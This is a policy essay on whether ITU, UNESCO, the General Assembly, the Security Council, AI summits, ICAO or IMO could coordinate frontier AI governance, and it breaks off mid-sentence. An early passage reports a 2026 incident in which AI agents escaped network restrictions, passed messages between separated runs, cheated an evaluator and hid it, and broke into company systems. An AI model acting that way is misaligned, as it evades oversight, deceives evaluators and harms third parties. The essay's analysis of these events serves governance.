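# UN Technical Agencies and Political Forums as Venues for Frontier AI Coordination

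## Frontier AI coordination and the venues on offer

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies build them. A general-purpose system can do many kinds of work, such as writing text, generating images and programming, whereas earlier AI products mostly did one job each. Since 2023, governments have tried to manage the risks of frontier AI together in several venues: the United Nations General Assembly in New York, UN technical agencies such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) in Geneva, and a series of summits whose host chooses the guests. These venues differ in who attends, what they can decide and whether anyone has to comply, so a government's choice of venue largely determines what it can achieve.

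### What the frontier is, and why its risks cross borders

The first intergovernmental definition of frontier AI dates from November 2023, when 28 countries, including the United States and China, met with the European Union at Bletchley Park in England. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, defines the frontier as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", along with some narrower systems with dangerous abilities. If "today's" means November 2023, the definition now covers a great many ordinary models, but if it means the present, it covers only the latest few. People generally take it to mean the present, so any body that writes rules for frontier AI has to keep updating which models they cover.

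Very few countries have frontier developers. *AI explained* (Dickinson 2026), a UN News summary of a report by the UN's scientific panel on AI, puts the United States' share of the computing power behind the leading AI supercomputers at about three-quarters and China's at about 15%. Companies in those two countries make most of the advanced models, while many developing countries depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit. A venue without the United States and China therefore cannot reach most frontier developers, and an agreement between only those two would leave out nearly everyone affected by the models.

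An incident in the summer of 2026 gave governments a concrete case to argue over. Between May and July, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) got past the network restrictions around OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests. They passed messages between runs meant to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human directed the individual steps. This account comes from *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the 40 experts whom the General Assembly appointed to assess the evidence. Booth (2026) reported for TIME, in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, that Hugging Face went to the local police before it knew whose models had attacked it.

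Two companies could in principle have settled a break-in between themselves with the help of ordinary national law, but the effects of this one went further. UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD), a UN body in Geneva, called for mandatory reporting after OpenAI notified it of activity that had targeted its system over 16,000 times, according to Arete News' *OpenAI 'rogue AI' incident tests safeguards debated at U.N.* (2026). There is also a more general argument for coordinating across borders. National law can punish a breach but can't show one country the near misses in another, and the Panel observes that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern.

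### Six jobs a venue could do

Coordination covers six functions that differ widely in difficulty, and a venue that suits one may be useless for another.

1. Shared science: governments settle on a common picture of what the systems can do and what harm they might cause. The nearest thing so far is the work of Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. More than 100 experts contributed, over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisers, and it makes no policy recommendations.

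2. Common standards and tests: each country measures the same thing in the same way. For AI this could mean one agreed test, before release, of whether a model helps a novice make a biological weapon, with a result that London, Tokyo and Washington would all accept. The test would need frequent revision, because models increasingly tell test settings apart from real use, as Bengio and colleagues warn.

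3. Incident reporting: developers tell a common body when something goes wrong. The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, proposed a 72-hour deadline in a report that it launched in Geneva in July 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report* (2026). A shared register would have given Hugging Face somewhere to turn besides the police, provided that OpenAI had by then noticed what its agents were doing.

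4. Political commitments: governments or companies make public promises without legal force. The Bletchley Declaration is one. Another is the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" by Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. A Finnish minister said that a UN summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, heeded it in November 2026, as Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026) records.

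5. Binding limits: states accept a legal duty. An AI example would be a treaty whose parties forbid their companies to release any model above an agreed danger threshold. At Bridgetown the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to develop a multilateral framework within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A framework can be a treaty or a declaration, so the word alone commits nobody to limits.

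6. Verification: somebody independent checks that the parties are keeping their word. For AI, inspectors might confirm that a data centre had not run a large training job that its owner failed to declare. Testing and verification are easy to run together. A test shows what a model can do, whereas verification shows whether a company or a state did as it agreed.

These functions depend on one another. Setting a limit requires a threshold and a test for it that both sides trust, and compliance can be verified only once there is a promise to comply with. Incident reporting depends on much less, since a company can report a break-in before anybody has agreed on the science behind it. The burden on governments also varies. Shared science requires a government to nominate a few experts, while verification requires it to let foreigners into data centres that it may regard as strategic assets.

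### The venues

A specialised agency has its own treaty, members and budget, and is linked to the UN by an agreement. The ITU is the main case here because it already sets technical standards for digital technology and holds the UN's largest regular AI event. It dates from 1865 and has 194 member states, and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations also take part. It mainly coordinates the global use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits and sets standards that let networks connect. Four other agencies are useful comparisons. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards for international flights, and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) does the same for shipping. The World Health Organization (WHO) receives states' mandatory reports of outbreaks that could spread, which is probably the closest existing parallel to international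 incident reporting for AI. UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture, has the most direct history with AI of the four, having adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) often appears in the same list, since its inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and many people want similar verification for AI. It is not strictly a specialised agency. Its 1957 agreement with the United Nations is much like the others, but it stands outside the Charter's category and reports to the General Assembly and, where necessary, to the Security Council. This difference may come to matter for AI because the Charter's category covers economic, social, cultural, educational, health and related fields but does not mention security. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), its press release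 on the summer's incident, the Scientific Panel suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. As governments come to agree, a specialised agency looks less suitable as a venue for AI coordination.

The General Assembly and the Security Council are political forums, where governments negotiate across subjects rather than within one technical field. In the Assembly, all 193 UN members have one vote each, and resolutions on subjects like AI are recommendations. The Security Council has 15 members and can bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a decision. At the Assembly's high-level week in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The Assembly's resolution 79/325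 of August 2025 set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting open to every government.

The AI summits, the G7 and the G20 are clubs with no treaty behind them, and whoever holds the chair largely sets the agenda. The AI summits began at Bletchley Park and moved on to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, with Geneva next in 2027. The G7 brings together seven rich democracies and the EU, so China is absent. The G20 adds China, India, Brazil and other large economies. All three also count as political forums. The AI summits fit the definition a little loosely because they have a single subject, but the heads of government and ministers who attend can trade AI off against other issues, which delegates to a standards meeting cannot do.

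### Why the General Assembly cannot give the ITU orders

The Charter makes the UN a looser arrangement than a single organisation with departments. Article 57 provides for linking the UN to organisations that governments have created by treaty and that have "wide international responsibilities" in the fields above. Under Article 63, the Economic and Social Council, a UN organ of 54 states, makes an agreement with each agency, and the General Assembly approves it. The Council may then coordinate the agencies by consulting them and making recommendations. The United Nations repertory of practice, a legal record of how UN organs have applied the Charter, also sorts the Council's dealings under this article into recommendations and consultations.

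The agreements themselves are just as mild. *The Constitutional Background*, from UNSCEB, the board of heads of UN organisations, reproduces typical clauses from the agreement with the International Labour Organization, in which the two sides "agree to consult together" and "to co-operate to the fullest extent possible" on staffing and budgets. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund promise even less, only to consult the UN "from time to time" on administrative matters.

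The UN General Assembly could request that the ITU test frontier models, but it could not require it to. The ITU is 80 years older than the UN Charter, and its authority comes from a treaty among its own members. Only those members, voting in the ITU's own meetings, can enlarge its mandate (the subjects and powers they have given it). Its work on AI rests on Resolution 214, which its members adopted at their Plenipotentiary Conference, the ITU's highest decision-making meeting.

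Almost the same governments vote in both places, so a determined majority could carry a decision from the General Assembly to the ITU. But telecommunications ministries and regulators tend to lead at the ITU while foreign ministries lead in the Assembly, and a state that loses an argument in one can reopen it in the other. The Assembly can act more directly by creating bodies that answer to it, as it did with the Scientific Panel, whose secretariat includes people from the ITU and UNESCO in a supporting role.

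The Security Council has stronger powers. Under Article 48 of the Charter, UN members must carry out its binding decisions, including through their action in the agencies they belong to, and Article 103 puts Charter obligations above those in any other treaty. In principle, the Council could oblige states to have an agency act on AI, but the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, could each veto such a decision.

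### Geneva, July 2026

The General Assembly's process and the ITU's both met in Geneva during the same week in July 2026, and the press had trouble telling them apart. Digital Watch's *Why Geneva's AI week matters more than a single summit* set out the timetable in advance, listing three overlapping events. The third was a long-running forum on digital development that grew out of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS).

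| Event | Dates in July 2026 | Who is behind it | Main business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | 6–7 | General Assembly | Discussion among governments, companies and civil society |
| AI for Good Global Summit | 7–10 | ITU | Exhibition, talks, standards and skills |
| WSIS Forum | 6–10 | ITU with other UN bodies | Digital development |

The Global Dialogue was meeting for the first time. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page presents it as a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing good practice, with the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. AI for Good, which the ITU launched in 2017, is part trade fair and part conference. Xinhua's *AI for Good Global Summit 2026 kicks off in Geneva* (2026) consists mostly of photographs, including shots of a dancing robot from a Chinese company and a Swiss robot doing martial arts.

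Even so, news coverage described both as UN summits. Euronews' *AI for Good summit takes place in Geneva* (2026) called the ITU's event "the UN AI summit" in its headline. Four days earlier, a UN News story carried by Global Issues as *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) had called the Dialogue "a major UN summit". The ITU did little to separate them. Its closing press release, *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026), put all three events under the label "Geneva Digital Week" and reported more than 12,000 participants from 177 countries. That figure counts attendance, mostly at an exhibition and a development forum, and does not show how many governments agreed on anything.

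The mix-up can also hide where work is starting. AI for Good took the step that week with the clearest path to a technical standard when it announced a Focus Group on Agentic AI, which is to develop frameworks for the digital identity of AI agents and for keeping their behaviour trustworthy and accountable. ITU focus groups do preparatory work, and their output becomes an ITU Recommendation (a voluntary technical standard) only if the ITU's members later take it up and approve it. In the list of six functions, this work belongs under common standards and tests, and it is some way short of setting any limits.

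The names of these meetings will still be confusing in 2027. The Global Dialogue moves to New York in May, and the next summit in the Bletchley series moves to Geneva, though it has no formal connection with the ITU's summit.

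## What each venue is authorised to do about AI

The ITU's members created it to deal with telecommunications. In Article 1 of its Constitution, a 1992 treaty, they agree to cooperate for the "improvement and rational use of telecommunications of all kinds", to help developing countries build networks and to spread the benefits of new communication technology. AI is not among these purposes, so the ITU's authority over it depends largely on what counts as telecommunications. An annex defines the word broadly, as any sending or receiving of "signs, signals, writing, images and sounds or intelligence of any nature" by wire, radio, optical or other electromagnetic means. Here "intelligence" has its older sense of news or information. On a plain reading, sending a chatbot's answer to a phone is telecommunication, but the data-centre computation that produced the answer is not.

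In practice, members abandoned that reading long ago. The ITU has worked on information and communication technology (ICT) more generally since its 1998 Plenipotentiary Conference, according to the Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026). ICT includes computing as well as transmission, so the ITU could take up AI under that heading without an amendment to Article 1. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, does not welcome this expansion and notes that members still disagree about how far the ITU's role in the internet should go.

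### Resolution 214

The ITU's members adopted their main decision on AI in Bucharest in October 2022, less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Under *Resolution 214* (2022), the ITU should, "within its mandate and core competencies", continue its work on AI "related to telecommunications/ICTs", such as studies and training on how AI can make networks more efficient, and foster networks on which others can deploy AI. Because the resolution applies only within the ITU's existing mandate, it cannot expand that mandate.

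The widest clause tells the Secretary-General to keep working with other UN agencies on uses of AI that help sustainable development, for instance through AI for Good. That covers a robot exhibition and many projects in farming and health. The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the resolution, and the closest phrase is "opportunities and challenges". The resolution also acknowledges that others were already writing standards and principles for AI, among them UNESCO, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and a joint committee of the two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, but its instructions to the ITU do not mention AI standards.

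This text clearly allows the ITU to study whether an AI system that manages a mobile network is reliable. Only a very generous reading would allow it to test whether a frontier model helps a novice make a biological weapon, since that has nothing to do with networks. A standard that let websites recognise an AI agent and trace it to its operator is harder to classify. Agents act over networks, as OpenAI's did in the summer of 2026, and identifying who is at the other end of a connection is familiar work for the ITU. If the ITU takes up frontier safety under its present mandate, it will probably do so through standards of this kind.

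### An attempt to add AI safety in 2024

Some members tried to add safety at the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly in New Delhi in October 2024, rather than at the Plenipotentiary Conference. The Assembly sets the work of the ITU's standards arm every four years. The proposal, the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity's *Draft new Resolution [APT-AI]* (2024), came from a regional group of governments. The Asia-Pacific Telecommunity's *New Res (AI)* page lists Yuan Zhang of China, with a China Telecom address, as the delegate in charge, assisted by colleagues from India, Malaysia and Iran.

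Their draft would have instructed the ITU's study groups, the committees of experts that write its standards, to develop Recommendations on AI safety and trustworthiness, with assessment procedures and tools. The groups would also have promoted studies of risk assessment, defences against adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model fail) and ways to reduce bias. But the draft defined safety as the absence of unacceptable risks "in telecommunication/ICT environments", which would have excluded a frontier model used for biology.

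Australia, Canada and the United States submitted a competing text, *Draft new Resolution [AUS/CAN/USA-AI]* (2024). Its title refers to AI technologies "in support of" telecommunications and does not mention safety. Australia is also a member of the Asia-Pacific group, so the group was not united.

The Asia-Pacific Telecommunity's *List of APT Common Proposal (ACPs) and Status* (2024) marks the safety proposal as "Agreed by Plenary", but the text the assembly agreed appears to be ITU's *Resolution 101* (2024), which omits the proposal's instructions on safety standards, risk assessment and bias. The resolution's title follows the competing draft almost word for word, and it tells study groups to continue applying AI to telecommunications, with attention to reliability and security among other things. Its preamble still mentions trustworthiness, but "safe" appears only in the name of a General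 Assembly resolution that it cites. At the ITU's development conference a year later, none of the 30 items in the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity's *List of APT Common Proposal (ACP)* (2025) concerned AI safety.

### What members decided in Doha

The Plenipotentiary Conference of November 2026 (PP-26) was the first since ChatGPT's release, and so the first chance to revise Resolution 214 in light of frontier AI. Few of the major participants wanted to do so.

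EU ministers had settled their position on 8 June. In the Council of the EU's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026), they support an ITU that is "focused on its mandate" and avoids duplicating other organisations. On AI, they back its continued work with other UN agencies on beneficial uses, giving AI for Good as an example. They also want ITU outcomes to fit existing regulatory frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, which would keep the ITU in a supporting role and leave regulation to the EU.

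In *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution*, published in CircleID a week before the conference opened, the telecommunications consultant Anthony Rutkowski described the six proposals to change Resolution 214. Five were modest and came from the African and Arab groups, the European regional body, Australia, and China, India and Viet Nam jointly. The United States went further, proposing to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", remove references to shared concerns and prohibit the ITU from work supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics. Rutkowski opposed the American proposal, which may colour his account, but the proposal itself is a public conference document.

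Taken literally, the prohibition would have applied to much more than the ITU's own standards. The ITU is part of the secretariat for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, and it runs a training course in AI governance that had drawn participants from 33 countries, according to ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026). It is hard to see how the ITU could have continued either activity. The proposal also reversed an American preference for working through existing UN agencies, which include the ITU. The Biden administration held that preference in April 2024 and considered new UN bodies for AI premature, according to Devex's *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*.

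The conference ended on 27 November with a consensus. Of the 194 member states, 179 took part and 158 signed the Final Acts, which collect the conference's decisions, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. According to the ITU's closing announcement, relayed in Gibson's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026), members will promote "the secure and interoperable use of AI technologies", support international AI standards and best practices "for more efficient, resilient" ICTs, and help developing countries build the skills to benefit from AI.

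On the public evidence, the ITU's scope on AI widened a little, as the headline of Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) suggests, but in a direction the ITU had already taken, and it did not reach frontier safety. Security and international standards are new at this level compared with the 2022 text, although the standards assembly had already covered both in Resolution 101. The purpose of the standards is still to improve networks, as it was in Bucharest, and the announcement does not refer to model safety, testing or incident reporting. The exact wording could change this assessment. The ITU posted the provisional Final Acts on 27 November, but only its authorised users can open them. The announcement does not mention the American prohibition, so nobody without access can rule out that some part of it survived.

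### How the ITU's mandate could grow

Members have three formal ways to expand the ITU's work on AI, which differ in how much they can add and how long they take.

| Route | Next regular chance | Votes needed | Ratification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution of a sector conference | 2028 for standards, 2029 for development | Majority of delegations present and voting | None |
| Resolution of the Plenipotentiary Conference | 2030 | Majority of delegations present and voting | None |
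| Amendment to the Constitution | 2030 | Two-thirds of accredited delegations with a vote | Binds only states that ratify |

A plenipotentiary resolution starts with a proposal, usually from a regional telecommunication group or a single government. Delegates negotiate the wording in committee, and the plenary adopts the result, nearly always by consensus, because a member that loses a vote can ignore a voluntary programme. Companies and civil society groups can attend as observers but cannot vote. The resolution does not need approval from any parliament. The Secretary-General carries it out and reports each year to the ITU Council, the 48 states that govern the organisation between conferences. The sector conferences then turn the general instruction into work for study groups, as the New Delhi assembly did with Resolution 101.

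The last of these steps can also expand a mandate by itself. At the ITU's 2025 development conference, Egypt proposed a further resolution on AI, which passed after Egypt answered concerns from regional groups and individual countries, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*. The resolution covers technical assistance and training, chiefly for developing countries. The article calls it a "binding recommendation", which is a contradiction in terms. The resolution guides the ITU's staff but does not bind governments.

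An amendment to the Constitution is much harder. Under Article 55, a government must submit its proposal at least eight months before the conference opens. Approval takes two-thirds of all accredited delegations with the right to vote, or about 120 at Doha's level of attendance, so an absent delegation in effect counts as a vote against. The amendment comes into force only among the states that ratify it, so the ITU could have one set of purposes for some members and another for the rest. Nobody expected any amendment in 2026. The United States proposed no change to the Constitution or to the Convention, the ITU's second basic treaty, in its *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026), which it dated 9 March, eight months to the day before the opening.

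Members could hold an extraordinary conference on a single subject before 2030 if two-thirds of them, or 130 states, agreed.

The ITU's AI work can also expand informally, without a change to its formal mandate, and so far most of its growth has happened this way. In 2024 the Asia-Pacific governments counted over 220 ITU standards on AI, published or in development. By March 2026 the Secretary-General's report counted over 470, though it included "related publications", so the two figures may not be comparable. The members did not revise Resolution 214 between those dates. The same report covers an advisory group on artificial general intelligence, a farm advice service in Lesotho and AI clubs in African schools, and it cites "multiple ITU and United Nations (UN) resolutions" as the authority for all of them. The ITU's snapshot of the 2026 session records that the Council "noted" the report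 (ITU (2026)), which in diplomatic usage usually means that it neither approved the report nor objected to it.

In the second week of the Doha conference, the ITU and the presidency of the COP31 climate talks also launched a pledge on AI's energy use, described in a press release from Antalya (ITU (2026)). Resolution 214 does not mention energy. The ITU can expand its AI work informally in this way as long as no government minds, but one that does can object at the next conference, as the United States did.

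### Where wider authority lies

UNESCO has a better claim than the ITU to cover AI as such. Its 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence applies to AI in general and at every stage of a system's life, from research to disposal. The Recommendation's ten principles include safety and security, human oversight, transparency and accountability, and it rejects the use of AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. UNESCO's members agreed to language on safety that the ITU's members left out of Resolution 214 a year later.

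UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence covers a broad field, but it has no threshold for dangerous capabilities and no agreed test, and it predates the models that now worry governments most. As a recommendation, it creates no duty to follow its principles. UNESCO's constitution does require members to submit it to their national authorities and report on what they have done, which is slightly more than an ITU standard requires. The United States was not a member when UNESCO's members adopted it.

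The General Assembly's remit is broad enough to include AI. Article 10 of the UN Charter allows it to discuss "any questions or any matters within the scope" of the Charter and to make recommendations to members or to the Security Council. In March 2024 it adopted its first resolution on AI by consensus, on a proposal from the United States with more than 120 co-sponsors (Sullivan, 2024, *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). In it, members resolved to "refrain from or cease the use" of AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law (GZERO Media, *The UN’s AI resolution*). That resolution left out military uses, but the Assembly later invited governments' views on those in resolution 79/239, and the United States was among those that replied. No specialised agency could have taken up both civilian and military uses.

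There are two limits. The Assembly should not make recommendations on a dispute that the Security Council is dealing with, unless the Council asks, and it cannot compel states to act on its advice. (The UN's own budget is the main exception, because members must pay the shares the Assembly sets.)

The General Assembly's power to create bodies is perhaps more useful for AI than its power to recommend. Article 22 lets it set up whatever subsidiary bodies it needs without a treaty, as it did with the Scientific Panel in resolution 79/325. Such a body can later become a specialised agency. The Assembly established the UN Industrial Development Organization as part of the UN in 1966, and states made it a specialised agency with its own constitution in 1985. An AI body could follow the same course, although 19 years is a very long time in this field. The Assembly can also open treaty negotiations,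 as it has for arms control, and any resulting treaty would bind the states that ratified it.

The Security Council's authority is narrower in subject and much stronger in effect. It must find a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression" under Article 39 before it can impose binding measures. The Charter leaves that finding to the Council, which has interpreted the terms broadly. In 2014 it called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. In 2004, in resolution 1540, it ordered every state to pass laws keeping weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups. Requiring every state to control the release of models that help make such weapons would not be a large legal step from these precedents.

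The Council has discussed AI since at least July 2023, when Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark spoke to it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, addressed it on 23 September 2026. So the obstacle to Council action on AI is the American and Chinese vetoes, not the Charter's list of subjects.

The AI summits are at the other extreme because they have no mandate. The host settles the agenda in consultation with the governments whose attendance it needs. The first was called the AI Safety Summit, and as priorities changed, later hosts chose new names, including the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. A host can therefore put a capability threshold on the agenda next year without asking 193 other governments, and the following host can remove it. Each host must also gather its own support. In New Delhi, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw told reporters that there was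 "huge consensus" on the declaration and that the hosts were trying to "maximize the number" of endorsements, which he hoped would pass 80, as Common Dreams reported. Signing was voluntary, and the declaration imposed no duty on the next host.

### Should members stretch the ITU's mandate?

The best argument for extending the ITU's mandate to AI safety is that member states have extended it before, and quickly. The move from telecommunications to ICT needed no amendment, and a single resolution at a Plenipotentiary Conference could add AI safety without ratification. A new agency would need a treaty, a budget and staff, and would probably take most of a decade. AI is also closer to telecommunications than it was in 2022, because people mostly reach frontier models over networks, and agents now use those networks to act on other people's systems. If an agent breaks into a foreign company,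 the victim needs to know whose agent it was and whom to call. Those are questions of identity, addressing and shared protocol, and the ITU has handled similar questions since the 19th century, first for telegraphs and later for telephones and radio.

There is also demand for an ITU role in AI. The 2024 draft from the Asia-Pacific governments refers to the "unique challenges" that developing countries face in keeping pace with AI. Most of them have no AI safety institute and little say over ISO's or the OECD's work, and the ITU may be the only technical body where they have a vote. In Doha, the ITU's Secretary-General, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, did not ask for a safety mandate, but she urged delegates to help countries with technologies that are "advancing faster than institutions can adapt to", according to Xinhua's *Int'l telecom body chief urges cooperation to bridge digital divide* (2026).

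People tend to underrate a legal objection to this. In 1993 the WHO asked the International Court of Justice whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful, given their effects on health. In 1996 the Court declined to answer, by eleven votes to three, because a specialised agency has only the powers its members gave it for its own field. The WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, but not with whether their use was legal. On the same day the Court did answer much the same question for the General Assembly. The ITU is in a similar position on AI. It can deal with AI's effects on networks, and perhaps with what AI does through them, but whether a model is too dangerous to release because it helps people make weapons looks much more like a question for the Assembly or the Security Council. The objection is weaker against standards for agent identity, since the Court also accepted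 that agencies have the powers they need to do their own job.

The Internet Society's main concern is duplication. It supports ITU studies on AI that are "scoped to ITU's technical remit" and coordinated with other standards bodies. It has an interest in limiting that remit, because a broader one could let the ITU take over work that the Internet Society wants to keep in bodies open to engineers and companies as well as governments. But there is precedent for its concern, since a 2012 conference on the ITU's telecommunications treaty split badly over the internet. A broad AI mandate might reopen that dispute, and governments that want more state control of networks could use AI safety as a justification. The ITU also coordinates satellites and radio frequencies, which no other body does, and the EU wants no nominal growth in what members pay. Without new money, a large new task would take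 resources from the ITU's existing work.

The politics seem to me the strongest objection to an ITU role in frontier safety. ITU standards are voluntary, so a safety standard works only if the developers and their home governments want it. A majority in Doha could in principle have outvoted the United States, which had just proposed to ban the ITU from AI governance, but the resulting mandate would have had very little to apply to. Members who want the ITU to work on frontier safety would probably do better to start small. They could propose to the 2028 standards assembly a common way to identify AI agents, or a common format for reporting what the agents have done. Either proposal would fit within the present mandate and would not require anyone to concede that the ITU governs AI.

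## How each venue makes rules and checks that they are kept

The ITU could take up a standard for identifying AI agents under its present mandate. The process would begin with a written contribution from a government or a member company to one of the ITU's study groups. Study groups work only on topics that the members have approved, called Questions. If no existing Question covered AI agents, the group would have to agree on a new one by consensus, and an advisory group would check that it fitted the study group's remit. Under *Resolution 1* (2022), the standards arm's rules of procedure, the ITU must consult every member state on any Question that has policy or regulatory implications or whose scope is in doubt. The Question then goes ahead only if at least 70% of the states that reply within two months support it, or if none reply. Members disagree so much about the ITU's role in AI that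 one of them would probably raise a doubt about the scope of a Question on AI agents.

Engineers from governments and companies would then write the draft, which often takes a year or more. Once finished, the draft would go through one of two approval routes, which differ in speed.

### Approving an ITU standard

Purely technical drafts take the fast route, the "alternative approval process". Once the study group consents to the text, the ITU posts it for a four-week "last call" in which governments and member companies can comment. If they find only typing errors, the text becomes a Recommendation without another meeting. If a comment raises a substantive issue, the drafters try to settle it and post the text for three more weeks, or they take it to the next meeting, where it passes unless at least two governments oppose it. Approval can take as little as 10 weeks from consent, according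 to Lightwave's *ITU-T accelerates standards process*, a trade magazine report on the route's introduction in 2000. Until 1988, members approved standards only at the end of each four-year cycle. The steps are unchanged in the edition of the rules now in force (ITU, 2024).

Drafts that have policy or regulatory implications, or whose scope is doubtful, go by default through the slow route, the "traditional approval process". The ITU announces at least three months in advance that a study group intends to approve the text, and only governments may respond. If fewer than 70% of the replies are favourable, the draft has to wait. Otherwise, the government delegations at the group's meeting can approve the text, but a formal objection from any one of them stops it. A delegation with misgivings can instead attach a note of its reservations or ask for four more weeks.

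A standard on frontier AI safety would start on the slow route. A standard for agent identity probably would too, because the ITU's examples of policy matters include numbering and addressing plans, and an agent's identifier is much like an address. On that route, the United States or China, acting alone, could block either standard. Supporters could try to move the draft to the fast route, but that takes consensus or, failing that, a vote of governments, and an opponent can ask to move it back at any time up to the last call. If the study group stays deadlocked, it can pass the draft to the 2028 standards assembly, where member states can settle it by majority vote.

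ITU Recommendations are voluntary whichever way they were approved, and the ITU does not check whether anyone follows them. Companies mostly comply because equipment that doesn't meet the standard fails to connect to everyone else's. A standard for agent identity might spread in the same way if websites refused to deal with unidentified agents. Safety tests lack this incentive, because a model that skips the test works just as well as one that passes.

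### The Radio Regulations

The ITU also maintains a binding treaty, the Radio Regulations, which divides the radio spectrum among uses such as broadcasting, mobile phones and satellites. Governments revise it at world radiocommunication conferences every three or four years, and the next is in Shanghai in 2027. Governments settle the outline of each agenda four to six years ahead, so that engineers can study whether a new service would interfere with existing ones. Delegates nearly always decide by consensus. Under Article 54 of the ITU Constitution, a state that signs the revision applies it provisionally as far as its own law allows. Under the same article, a state that has sent no decision within 36 months of the revision's entry into force counts as having accepted it.

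The ITU checks compliance mostly through a register. Governments notify it of the frequencies and satellite orbits they want to use, ITU staff examine whether each filing meets the rules, and an entry in the register gives the user international recognition and protection from interference. A board of 12 elected experts deals with disputes. In 2024, after complaints from several European governments, the board asked Russia to stop interfering with their satellites, but it could not impose a penalty. States generally keep to the Radio Regulations because a country that jams its neighbours soon has its own signals jammed. A government that tolerates a dangerous AI model does not face retaliation in kind, so states would need some other reason to comply with an AI treaty.

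### ICAO standards and safety audits

Aviation rules are harder to sort into binding and voluntary. A proposal usually comes from a government or one of ICAO's expert panels. The Air Navigation Commission, a group of 19 aviation specialists nominated by governments, reviews it and asks all member states for comments. The Council, which consists of 36 states elected by the members, then decides whether to adopt it. ICAO says this process usually takes about two years from proposal to adoption. It manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices.

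The legal basis for ICAO's standards is the Chicago Convention of 1944 (United Nations Treaty Series, 1948). Under Article 90, the Council adopts a standard by a two-thirds majority. The standard then takes effect without parliamentary ratification within three months, or a longer period set by the Council, unless a majority of all member states register their disapproval.

A state can still depart from a standard. In Article 37 states promise only to work together towards the "highest practicable degree of uniformity". Article 38 lets any state that finds a standard impracticable, or considers a different rule necessary, notify ICAO of the difference. If the standard is an amendment, the state must do so within 60 days. ICAO then tells the other states. Lawyers usually treat a standard as binding on states that have filed no difference, but this was disputed from the start. Panama signed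 the convention on the understanding that its technical annexes were "recommendations only, and not binding obligations".

Most of the pressure to comply comes from other states. Article 33 obliges them to recognise a foreign aircraft's or pilot's certificate only if the rules behind it are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards, so a country with lax rules puts its airlines' foreign routes at risk. Since 1999 ICAO has also audited whether governments can supervise their own airlines, and it publishes the results. After a 2015 audit found serious failings in Thailand's oversight, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers, while ICAO itself grounded no aircraft. An AI body modelled on ICAO could check whether a government has the staff and legal powers to oversee its frontier developers, without handling any models itself.

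A state can also bring a formal complaint against another state to the Council. Either side can appeal the Council's decision, and Article 88 provides for suspending the votes of a state found in default. States have rarely used this procedure. The Council first ruled on the merits of a dispute in May 2025, when it found Russia responsible for the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. Australia and the Netherlands had brought the case three years earlier, and Russia appealed the ruling to the International Court of Justice.

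### Tacit acceptance at the IMO

In the 1960s, ships were changing faster than governments could update shipping treaties, a problem familiar to anyone drafting an AI treaty. An amendment came into force only after a set share of the parties, usually two-thirds, had formally accepted it. Governments adopted amendments to the 1960 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety, six times between 1966 and 1973. According to IMO's *Conventions*, none received enough acceptances to enter into force. This was probably due more to delay than to opposition. Each acceptance took paperwork and sometimes parliamentary time, and a change to the rules on lifeboats or fire doors was seldom urgent for any one government.

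In 1974 governments wrote a new SOLAS that included the stranded amendments, and they reversed the default. Under tacit acceptance, a rule binds every party that does not object by a deadline. An amendment to the technical annex now goes through these steps:
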